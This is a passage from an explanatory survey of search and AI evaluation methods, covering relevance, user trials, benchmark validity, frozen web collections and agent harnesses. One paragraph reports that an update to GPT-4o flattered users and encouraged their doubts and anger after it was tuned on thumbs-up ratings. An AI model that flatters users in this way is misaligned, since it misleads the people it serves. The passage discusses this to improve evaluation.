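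Organisers can also replace questions continually, for instance by asking people to write ones that the current best model gets wrong. Akhtar and colleagues favour regular updates of this sort. Hardt's group has formalised the idea, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under it can stall after a few rounds. Questions chosen because one model fails them may also be unusual, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary work.

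Thomas and colleagues suggest that when a test is saturated, its organisers should re-examine what it was supposed to measure. If systems score close to 100% and searchers are still unhappy, harder questions of the same kind may not help. The organisers would do better to change the test so that its scores agree more closely with what searchers want.

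## Whether a higher score means a more useful system

Organisers who want scores to match what searchers want must first measure how well they already match. A higher score on a test collection implies that people will be better off with that system. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) note in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* that researchers rarely checked this in the field's early decades. When researchers began to check, around 2000, several found that people did about as well with the lower-scoring system.

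### What counts as relevant

Information retrieval researchers have never agreed on what makes a document relevant. The Cranfield and TREC evaluations considered only whether it was on topic. In the early 1970s, the theorist William Cooper argued that evaluators should instead judge a system by how useful it is to the person searching, who may have already read an on-topic document or be unable to understand it.

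Cooper also proposed a way to measure usefulness, which Sanderson describes in a footnote. Experimenters would visit a place where people used a search system and observe a random sample of them doing their own searches. Some users would get the existing system and others a new one, without knowing which.

Tefko Saracevic, who wrote about relevance for several decades, distinguished more meanings. A document may match the words of the query, be about the right subject, tell the reader something new, help with the task at hand, or leave the reader satisfied. These can come apart, as they might for a patient who searches for the side effects of a drug:

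| Page | On topic? | Helps the patient decide? | Satisfies the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical paper on the drug's chemistry | Yes | No | No |
| An official leaflet that confirms a serious risk | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A reassuring page that gets the risk wrong | Yes | No, it misleads | Yes |

A topical assessor would mark all three pages relevant.

Early surveys of real searchers found similar gaps. Tagliacozzo surveyed about 900 users of MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and 18% seemed dissatisfied even though their searches had retrieved many relevant documents. In a later study, medical students answered clinical questions after searching MEDLINE, and their marks did not correlate with the precision or recall of their searches.

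### Giving people the better system

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, published by Hersh, Turpin and colleagues in 2000, reported the first attempt to test whether systems that score higher on a test collection also work better for the people using them. They first tried several formulas for weighting the words in a query on 14 topics from earlier TRECs. The best formula, from the same family as BM25, had an average precision of 0.385. This was 81% higher than the 0.213 for TF-IDF, an older formula that favours documents that often contain the query's rarer words.

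The researchers then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search a collection of *Financial Times* articles. Each person searched three topics with one formula and three with the other, through identical interfaces, and had 20 minutes per topic. One task was to find as many countries as possible that imported Cuban sugar. The researchers measured what share of the known correct answers each person's saved documents covered.

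That share averaged 0.33 with the old formula and 0.39 with the new one. The 18% improvement was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

The 81% improvement in score was measured on different topics from the ones people searched. When Hersh and colleagues calculated average precision on the six topics that people had searched, the new formula was only 17.6% ahead, which was almost the same as the improvement in the searchers' results. This may be a coincidence, since the change in average precision on single topics ranged from a fall of 57% to a rise of 319%. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that better scores don't help searchers. It mainly shows that six topics and 24 people are too few to detect an improvement of this size.

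Turpin and Hersh ran a similar experiment in 2001 in which people had to answer questions, and again found no significant difference between the systems.

Turpin and Scholer (2006) avoided uncertainty about the size of the lead by constructing ranked lists with chosen levels of average precision. Thirty people worked through 50 topics. They found their first relevant document about as quickly with poor lists as with good ones. They found slightly more relevant documents with the better lists, but only when the difference in average precision was large.

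The result for speed is less surprising given what average precision measures. If a topic has ten relevant documents, a list with only one of them, ranked first, has an average precision of 0.1, while a list with five of them in the first five places has 0.5. Someone who needs only one relevant document finds it at the top of either list.

Smith and Kantor tested a much cruder difference between systems. They asked 36 people to research 12 topics each on a web search engine. One version of it left out the best results and started its list at rank 300. The researchers found no significant difference in how successfully people found relevant pages. People with the worse version issued more queries, which seems to have made up for its poor results.

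### Studies that found agreement

Other researchers did find that scores were related to people's performance or likely satisfaction. Allan and colleagues damaged perfect rankings by varying amounts and gave people many hours to mark the relevant passages. People did better with higher-scoring rankings, mainly when the difference in scores was large. Huffman and Hochster had one group of assessors judge the top three results for 200 queries and another judge how satisfied a searcher would be. The DCG of the top three results correlated with the satisfaction ratings.

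Sanderson and colleagues ran a larger test using TREC submissions. They chose 79 pairs of search results from 19 runs on 30 topics. The two lists in a pair had the same number of relevant documents in the top ten, so the differences were fairly subtle. Online workers saw the lists side by side, with a description of what the searcher wanted, and chose the better one. On average, eight workers saw each pair for each version of the searcher's need.

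To catch careless workers, the researchers made one in five comparisons a trap, in which one list was for a completely different topic. They rejected all the answers from 46 of the 342 workers for failing a trap, which left 296 workers. The experiment cost just under $60, including pilot studies.

The workers tended to prefer the list with the higher score. nDCG and expected reciprocal rank matched their preferences best. Expected reciprocal rank gives less credit to a document if those above it have probably already satisfied the searcher. The researchers still saw much room for improvement in the measures.

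This is good evidence that people can recognise a higher-scoring list when they see it beside a lower-scoring one. But the workers read only titles and short extracts, and they had no task to complete. They also worked from a written description of the information need, much as TREC's assessors do, which probably brought their choices closer to the assessors' judgements than a real searcher's would be.

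### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is statistical. In a side-by-side comparison, each person sees both lists for the same topic, so differences between people and topics largely cancel out, as they do when an evaluator compares two AI models question by question. Hersh and colleagues couldn't have the same person search the same topic twice, because the person would remember the answers. Their results therefore also reflected differences in people's skill, knowledge and persistence.

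Joachims found a similar contrast in click records. People who used search engines of different quality clicked at almost the same average rank, because they chose the most promising result on the page they were given. When Joachims merged the results of two engines into one list, people clicked more often on results from the better engine.

People also compensate for bad systems, which can hide even a large difference. Suppose engine A returns a useful page for 80% of queries and engine B for 50%, and a searcher tries up to three different queries before giving up. If each attempt is independent, the results are:

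| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first query | 80% | 50% |
| Success within three queries | 99% | 88% |
| Average number of queries | 1.24 | 1.75 |

The 30-point gap shrinks to about 12 points, but people using engine B search about 40% more. A study that counts only successes will miss much of the better engine's benefit, some of which shows up in the number of queries or minutes people need.

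The way people judge answers also matters. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compares two systems from one team, both of which search for documents and then write an answer from them. In the first batch of 17 topics, one system covered more of the points on the assessors' list, but people who compared the whole answers preferred the other. In the second batch of 25 topics, the assessors first wrote their own lists of important facts from the documents, and then preferred the system that had lost the first comparison. Writing the lists may have made them pay more attention to coverage, but the topics also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

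### How the Web Track missed the value of links

User studies mostly examine whether a difference in score is large enough to matter, but a test can also rank systems in the wrong order. Links between pages are extremely useful for web search. Yet Thomas and colleagues recall that several groups tried using links to improve their rankings in the early years of TREC's Web Track, and concluded that they were at best no help and probably made results worse. The results were misleading because TREC's tasks and its standard of relevance did not represent what people do on the web.

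Suppose someone searches for an airline's name to find its website. Engine A matches words and returns ten articles about the airline. Engine B also uses links, and ranks the airline's website first because thousands of sites link to it using the airline's name. Its other nine results are four articles about the airline and five irrelevant pages. If an assessor counts any page about the airline as relevant, engine A has a precision of 1.0 in the top ten and engine B has 0.5, even though only engine B returned the website the person wanted.

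The reliability checks would not have caught this mistake. Another assessor with the same instructions would also have preferred engine A, and engine A would have scored higher on another 500 topics of the same kind. IR research has found that rankings hold when the assessors change, but the rankings can still be wrong, because all the assessors may be applying the same unsuitable standard.

### Whether the gap can be closed

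Justin Zobel, who devised the early test of pooling, has long worried about this problem. In his 2007 talk *Measures of Measurements*, he said that a system's ability to help people is only weakly connected to the measurement of that ability, and that the connection depends on assumptions the researcher may not be aware of.

Fifteen years later, Zobel (2022) went further in *When Measurement Misleads*, arguing that an experiment on a fixed test collection can never close the gap between scores and human satisfaction. The argument applies to scores in general, so better assessors or a better formula wouldn't answer it. A score leaves out most of what a person does and wants, and developers who try to raise it may improve only the part it captures and make the rest worse.

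Zobel draws here on two ideas from economics. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. According to the Lucas critique, a pattern in past data may disappear when policymakers rely on it, because people change their behaviour in response. In search, average precision may have tracked usefulness among systems that nobody had tuned to it, but it may do so less well among systems tuned for years to raise their scores.

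BCS IRSG's *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems* reproduces Zobel's closing advice to researchers. They should choose a measure that matches their aim when they design the experiment. If they tune a system to one measure, they should verify the result in a way that doesn't depend on that measure. They should also look at how results vary between individual cases instead of treating the cases as interchangeable.

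Thomas and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, consider Zobel's claim a reasonable hypothesis but object that it leaves open how small the gap must be and how to measure it. They propose comparing the evaluation with "gold" assessments, made by people who know the subject and needed the information themselves. If these people consistently prefer the systems that score higher, the evaluation is probably valid.

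The two positions are more compatible than they look. A developer choosing between two ranking formulas needs a measure that usually gives the higher score to the one searchers prefer, even if it measures their satisfaction imperfectly. Zobel's argument still implies that the developer has to keep checking the measure, because one that was right last year may fail on systems built to score well on it.

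Gold assessments can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Thomas and colleagues give the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings from real users. The ratings accurately recorded what people liked, which wasn't all that OpenAI wanted from the model. Netflix had earlier tuned its recommendations to attract clicks when it wanted people to keep their subscriptions. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend several evaluations that are as different as possible, because an improvement on all of them is less likely to come from a fault in any one.

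### Six principles, and a system made worse on purpose

Thomas and colleagues organise their advice into six principles:

| Principle | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Define the target | State what the score should measure, clearly enough for someone else to apply the definition |
| Theoretical consistency | Check that the score rises and falls when theory says it should |
| Reliability | Repeat the evaluation and vary details that shouldn't matter |
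| Concurrent validity | Compare the score with other measures of the same thing |
| Predictive validity | Check that the score predicts the outcome people care about |
| Careful examination | Read individual cases, and accept that some error will remain |

Even a simple analytical choice can make results less reliable. In live experiments at Microsoft's Bing, results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person.

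Agreement between two measures, the test of concurrent validity, is also weaker evidence than it seems. People may click on results whose titles contain the query's words, and a scoring formula may reward the same pages. The clicks and the formula would then agree even though neither measured relevance.

The most practical test in the framework is controlled degradation, which belongs under predictive validity. It is much easier to make a system worse on demand than to make it better. At Bing, the researchers damaged features such as spelling correction and the handling of synonyms, then checked whether their method of labelling relevance detected the change. For systems that write answers, they removed sources and altered the style of the text. By varying the amount of damage, an evaluator can also find out how large a difference must be for the score to detect it.

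An evaluator could take a list of ten relevant results and replace the last one with an off-topic page, then the last three, then the last five. Precision in the top ten would fall from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant result and would stay at 1.0, so it would be a poor measure of a system whose users need many documents.

The same method would work on an AI coding benchmark. Its makers could take correct solutions, break one required feature in each, and count how many still passed the hidden tests. If 10 of 100 broken solutions passed, the makers would know that the tests were too weak and which ones to repair.

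A score should fall when a system is deliberately made worse, but this is only a minimum requirement. Smith and Kantor's degraded search engine, which showed results starting from rank 300, was presumably much worse than the original, and any sensible ranking measure would have given it a lower score. Its users still found what they needed. A degradation test shows that a score responds to the quality of the output, but not that this quality matters to users, or that the score will rise with a new kind of improvement, such as the use of links.

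### How AI benchmarks justify their scores

Most makers of AI benchmarks haven't tested them in these ways. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for full review.

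| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Present evidence or arguments for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

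When benchmark makers did give a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design was realistic.

The choice of questions can also undermine a benchmark. In 12.3% of cases the makers relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle the same problems with larger numbers.

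Two reviewers independently checked 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers few of the benchmarks that AI companies develop themselves, which often matter most in decisions about frontier models.

#### Benchmarks that measure something else

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing benchmarks measure what they claim to by comparing how they rank models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. If a reasoning benchmark agrees just as closely with a knowledge benchmark, there is little evidence that the two measure different abilities. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in the main analysis, after excluding four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems.

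Desai and colleagues found that model rankings often agreed as closely between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two benchmarks of the same kind. This may be because strong models are better at most things, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove this effect. Even so, a developer can't use a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence of an ability separate from knowledge.

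A benchmark's format also mattered. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For instance, multiple-choice refusal tests behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

The most worrying case is BBQ, which is often the only social bias test developers report when they release a commercial model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, so a developer could raise the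 score by improving a model's reasoning and appear to have reduced its bias.

Some benchmarks passed the test. As expected, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on a benchmark for excessive refusal also correlated much more strongly with scores on other such benchmarks than with scores on any capability test.

### Trials with people

Comparing benchmarks with one another can't show whether a high-scoring model helps anyone. To find out, researchers need to do the equivalent of IR's user studies by randomly giving some people an AI model and testing whether they do better than people without it.

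A model can answer written questions about laboratory methods and still be little help to a beginner carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

This is more direct evidence about what novices could do with those models than a written test could provide. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the models gave no help, because a trial of this size can miss a large effect if few people succeed. Suppose that half of the 153 participants had AI help, and that 10% of the others completed the tasks. If the help doubled the success rate to 20%, the trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The chance would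 reach 80% only if the help raised the rate to about 27%. To rule out a doubling, a safety team would therefore need to look at the range of effects consistent with the data, not only at whether the result was significant.

The trial also tested only novices using particular models. Experts might use the same models more effectively, and later models might help novices more. Evaluators can run a benchmark on a new model within hours, while a laboratory trial takes months, so they will probably use trials to find out which benchmark scores correspond to real assistance. A single trial can't establish that relationship, because they would need results for several models with different scores.

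Usefulness is easier to test with software developers because they complete many tasks. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%. If METR had only asked the developers whether AI saved time, it would have reached the opposite conclusion.

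The models available then could already solve a good share of benchmark tasks drawn from similar projects. But a benchmark counts a task as solved when the code passes its tests, while an experienced developer using the model also has to write the instructions, wait for the output, and check and tidy the code. A developer who already knows the project well may make the change faster without the model.

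In February 2026, METR reported on an attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR didn't trust the estimate much, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either declined to take part or left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit, and such trials will become harder to run as people come to depend on the tools. One alternative would be to compare two AI models, as IR researchers compare two search engines, since few people would refuse to take part just to avoid a slightly older model.

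### A worked case: school mathematics problems

GSM8K, a set of math word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021, is too easy to separate today's best models, but it is simple enough to show how an evaluator could apply the six principles. Bean and colleagues also use it as an example. A problem of this kind might read: "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 26.

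The evaluator would first define what the benchmark is meant to measure. The GSM8K paper describes the dataset as a set of school problems that use basic arithmetic, but also as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability", which is much broader. It is safer to claim that GSM8K measures the ability to solve short word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and the steps that follow test only that claim.

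For theoretical consistency, the evaluator would check that problems with more steps are harder. If the test is meant to measure working out what to calculate, changing 12 trays to 1,247 should make little difference, but a model without a calculator might get the multiplication wrong. The creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues suggest having every model give its answer as an expression, here 12 × 8 − 70, which the marking software would calculate. Neither a model's arithmetic nor its access to a calculator would then affect the score.

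The test set has 1,319 problems, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of problems. To check reliability, the evaluator would also run each model several times and reword the problems.

To check concurrent validity, the evaluator would compare GSM8K scores with scores on a newly written set of similar problems and on a reading comprehension test. Models should score about as well on the new problems, but Bean and colleagues report that they did significantly worse on one such set, which suggests that some had learned the original problems. If the reading test ranked models identically to GSM8K, it would be unclear whether GSM8K measured anything beyond reading and general ability.

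Controlled degradation, which means deliberately removing information from a question, would help to test predictive validity. For example, the evaluator could remove the sentence about selling 70 rolls but still ask how many are left after the sale. A model that understood the problem should reply that a number is missing. If it still answered 26, it would almost certainly have memorised the original problem.

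Such a test still wouldn't show whether the model is useful. A school choosing a mathematics tutor would care how well pupils learn to solve problems on their own. It could randomly assign classes to two models and test the pupils a few weeks later without either model. Pupils who used the model with the higher GSM8K score might do worse if it simply gave them the answers.

Finally, the evaluator would read a sample of the model's solutions, including ones marked correct. A solution can reach 26 through faulty steps that cancel out, and checking only the final number won't reveal the error. GSM8K's creators published no error analysis, but later researchers sorted the mistakes into types and used them to improve models.

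## Testing systems that interact with people or a changing world

A pupil working with an AI tutor reads each reply before deciding what to ask next, so two pupils who start with the same problem can have very different conversations. Test collections leave out this kind of exchange. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, lists the assumptions of the Cranfield method, which include a fixed set of documents and a single query that the system answers with a single ranked list.

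Those assumptions make relevance judgements reusable. Suppose instead that a system can follow its first search with any of ten others, and each of those with another ten. That makes 100 routes, and a new system may take one that no earlier system took. It then reaches documents that nobody has judged, and the scoring counts them as irrelevant.

The searcher's next query also depends on what the system has returned. Suppose someone who wants to know how fast jaguars run types "jaguar speed". Engine A returns pages about cars, so the person tries again with "jaguar animal speed". Engine B answers the first query, so the person stops. An experimenter who recorded the session with engine A has a second query that engine B's users would not have typed.

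### Experiments with real searchers

The most direct solution is to have people use the systems. TREC's first formal interactive track, at TREC-3, compared people with automatic systems, according to *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (2024). By 1997 the track was trying to compare systems across research sites. Paul Over's report in NIST's *Proceedings* (1997) describes a trial of 12 systems on six topics and 210,158 *Financial Times* articles.

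Each site had its own searchers, so a high score could come from a good system or good searchers. To separate the two, every site also tested the same control system, ZPRISE. Suppose site X's searchers find 50% of the answers with their new system and 40% with the control, while site Y's find 55% and 50%. Site Y has the higher score, but site X's system improves on the control by 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for site Y's.

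The control was useful at Oregon Health Sciences University, where the new system made searchers combine words with operators such as AND and OR. The searchers there found fewer aspects of the topics than average overall but more than average with the control, so they were evidently good searchers whose results were lowered by the new system.

Subtracting the control's score also adds noise. If each of the four averages in the example has an independent chance error of three points, the difference between the two new systems' scores has an error of 4.2 points, and the difference between their improvements over the control has an error of six. Over's analysis found that the systems differed as a group, but no single pair differed significantly. Differences between topics dominated the results. At Rutgers University, one version of a system scored 0.53 and another scored 0.46. Only four people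 had used each version, and the difference wasn't significant.

For TREC-8, the organisers raised the minimum number of searchers per site from eight to 12 and used a Latin square, as NIST's *Interactive Track* explains. In the simplest version, one person uses the new system on topic 1 and the control on topic 2, and a second person does the reverse. Each system then gets one search from each person and one on each topic, so a skilled searcher or an easy topic helps both systems equally. This improved comparisons within a site, but the organisers gave up on comparing sites. *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report*, by Hersh and Over, describes a design meant only for comparisons within a site.

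Researchers in video search instead held live contests in front of conference audiences. A contest gives every team the same tasks under the same conditions, but its scores still depend on both the software and the skill of the person using it. Neither contests nor site experiments produce an answer key that can score later systems without new searchers.

### Recorded sessions and simulated users

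TREC's Session Track, which ran from 2011 to 2014, used recorded searches instead of live searchers. *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) explains that systems received a log of a person's past search and had to improve the results for the last query. For example, if the log showed that the person had ignored every page about cars, that would help a system interpret "jaguar".

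Other researchers could easily reuse these tests. The 2012 edition had 98 sessions averaging three queries each, and assessors had judged about 372 documents per topic, according to *An Extended Relevance Model for Session Search* (2017). *Lexical Query Modeling in Session Search* (2016) tested its methods on all four editions. But the sessions were recorded, so the searchers couldn't react to a new system. The track could show whether a system made good use of a search history, but not whether the system would have helped the person search more successfully.

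TREC's Dynamic Domain Track, which ran from 2015 to 2017, replaced the searcher with a program. The organisers divided each topic into subtopics. After each search, the program used stored judgements to tell the system which results were relevant and to which subtopic, so the system could adjust its next search. One of the track's measures, the Cube Test, gave higher scores to systems that found useful material quickly. CLEF, the European counterpart of TREC, developed the idea further in 2018.

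A simulated user is inexpensive to run and retains no answers from earlier tests, but its quality is limited by its relevance judgements and its model of a person. If a system returns a relevant document that no assessor has read, the simulator can't confirm that it is relevant. The system loses credit for the document and may also abandon a promising line of search, so one missing judgement can make every later step worse. Real searchers also misread pages, get bored and change their minds about what they want, and a simulator does these things only if it is programmed to.

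### Experiments on live search engines

Search engine companies can test a new version on their own visitors, who have real needs and react to what they see. They can randomly show some visitors the old ranking and others the new one. They can also merge the two rankings and compare how many clicks each one's results get, as Joachims did.

Such experiments need a lot of traffic. Suppose 60% of searches lead to a useful page and a new ranking would raise this by half a percentage point. An experiment would need about 150,000 searches on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large search engine gets that many in minutes, but a university has no such audience. TREC's OpenSearch track gave researchers some access to real users in 2016 and 2017 by showing their rankings on academic search engines. A live experiment also compares only the versions included in it. Testing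 another version later requires new visitors, who may be searching for different things by then.

### Keeping the test up to date

Even a test with one query and one ranked list goes out of date as its documents change. LongEval, a yearly exercise at CLEF, measures this effect with monthly copies of data from Qwant, a French search engine. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams built their systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023, then ran them on later months without retraining. The relevance judgements came from a statistical model of clicks, because hiring assessors to judge results for 182,757 queries would have cost too much.

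Kendall's tau between the rankings for March and May 2023 was 0.930, and between March and August it was 0.893. The scores themselves were much less stable:

| System | nDCG@10, March | nDCG@10, August |
|---|---|---|
| Team RACOON's best run | 0.546 | 0.368 |
| Baseline that promotes pages people clicked in the past | 0.529 | 0.374 |
| Team RISE | 0.487 | 0.381 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.254 |

The BM25 formula didn't change, so its 10% drop suggests the August test was somewhat harder. The first two systems both used clicks from earlier months and lost about 30%, presumably because those clicks had aged. RISE came fourth or lower on some measures in March but had the best nDCG@10 in August. A company choosing a system in March would therefore have wanted to know how quickly each system's advantage would fade.

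Click data also miss relevant pages that the engine didn't show, because people couldn't click on them. The resulting judgements resemble a pool with a single contributor. In a parallel task on scientific papers, one team reasoned that most of the "relevant" documents must already be near the top of the existing engine's results, so it built its system by making small changes to those results. Rankings in that task were less stable, with a tau of 0.50 between two snapshots about two months apart, although one snapshot had only 99 test queries.

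#### FreshStack a year later

*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same questions against two versions of a document collection. It used the FreshStack benchmark's 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a software library for building AI applications. The documents came from ten software projects as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own project shrank by 67% between those dates.

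The researchers broke the original answers into 640 key facts and had a language model check whether any document supported each one. Only one fact had lost its support by 2025, so 202 of the 203 questions remained answerable. Much of the material had moved, though. LangChain's project supplied 51% of the relevant documents in 2024 and 25% in 2025, while other projects, including its competitor LlamaIndex, supplied a larger share than before.

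Kuissi and colleagues then ranked 14 search systems on both snapshots, with new judgements for each snapshot. Only one of the 91 pairs of systems changed order when ranked by the share of relevant documents in the top 50 (tau 0.978), but 14 pairs changed order when ranked by the share of key facts that the top 20 documents covered (tau 0.692). The second measure matters more to a programmer who needs a complete answer, so the higher tau overstates the test's stability.

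"Answerable" here means only that the documents still support the old solution, even if programmers now have a better one, because the key facts came from the old answers. Kuissi and colleagues point out that in a source like Wikipedia the correct answer may change, and the test's makers might then need to write new key facts for each snapshot.

### A frozen web for research agents

AI agents that research questions on the web pose both difficulties, because they choose each search after reading the last results and the web changes between tests. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short, hard-to-find answers, lets agents use live search. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search is realistic, but researchers can't control it or repeat the experiment. If an agent fails, they also can't easily tell whether it searched badly or reasoned badly.

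In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. They discarded questions for which o3 found no evidence or a page wouldn't download, which left 1,005. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue and searching for more evidence where it was missing. They confirmed 830 questions.

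The researchers also added misleading documents to the collection so that the right ones would not be too easy to find. To get them, they used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages that a commercial search engine returned for those. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

Because the documents are fixed, researchers can change the search tool and keep the model the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural search system, using models available in August 2025:

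| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with neural search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

Better search helped every model, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 when all three used BM25 but lost to both when they used neural search, so their ranking depended on the search tool.

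To test reasoning separately, the researchers gave two models all the evidence documents so they could answer without searching. GPT-4.1 rose to 93.5% and Qwen3-32B to 83.3%, so most of their earlier failures came from not finding the evidence. Some came from seeing too little of it, because the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score with neural search rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

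#### What freezing gives up

The remaining questions are those whose evidence o3 or a student could find, so they may be easier than the 436 that were dropped. The collection is also tiny compared with the web, and its builders chose every document with these questions in mind. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding millions of unrelated web pages, bringing the total to 9.77 million documents. They call this a tenfold increase, but it is nearly hundredfold.

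Neural search still beat BM25 on the larger collection, and the researchers concluded that 100,000 documents were enough. But its advantage shrank, falling from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B. They ran this check on only two agents, and both scored about 10% at best. The check supports the claim that neural search is better, but it is weak evidence of how well a strong agent would do on the web.

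Later work has made the frozen collection larger. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions using 553 million web documents that other people had gathered for a different purpose. It keeps a question only if those documents support every step of the reasoning. Agents can also search a frozen collection in new ways. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents directly with command-line tools instead of a search engine. The benchmark can still score the agent because it grades the final answer, regardless of which documents the agent returned.

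A larger collection still can't show whether an agent notices that a page is out of date or copes with a site that is down. An evaluator who cares about these abilities could compare agents on the frozen test, then run the best ones on a smaller live test, repeated over several days, to check how well they work on the real web.

### The software around the model

An AI agent consists of a model and a wrapper, also called a harness or scaffold. The wrapper is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what stays in its memory as the conversation grows. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard wrapper and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own wrapper. Developers often announce new models based on smaller differences than this.

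Most such comparisons run each combination only once, although Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of up to six points between runs of an unchanged agent. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changing the wrapper with rerunning the same agent. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. Among the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the wrapper typically altered the result on 13%, the same share as rerunning the agent. Averaged over the seven models, the wrappers scored within 1.5 points of one another.

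An average can hide large effects on particular models, though. These are the numbers of tasks that two of the models solved in each of two runs, out of 45:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |

HY4-Preview scores higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with one wrapper and lower with the other. Seven models form 21 pairs, so chance alone might reverse the order of at least one pair, but DeepSeek's 14-point gain with OpenCode appeared in both runs. Another model scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode on a larger set of tasks, apparently because OpenCode didn't let it continue when a reply reached the length limit.

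The wrapper can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its score much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one wrapper and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each of the three wrappers tested.

#### Why more tasks don't help

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalisability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks from one large leaderboard, rankings of complete agents (a particular model in a particular wrapper) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models across wrappers had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84.

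Adding tasks can't close this gap. If M is the variance between models, W is the variance that arises because some models suit some wrappers, and w is the number of wrappers tested, then

reliability with unlimited tasks = M / (M + W/w)

If M and W are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.50 with one wrapper but can reach 0.80 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

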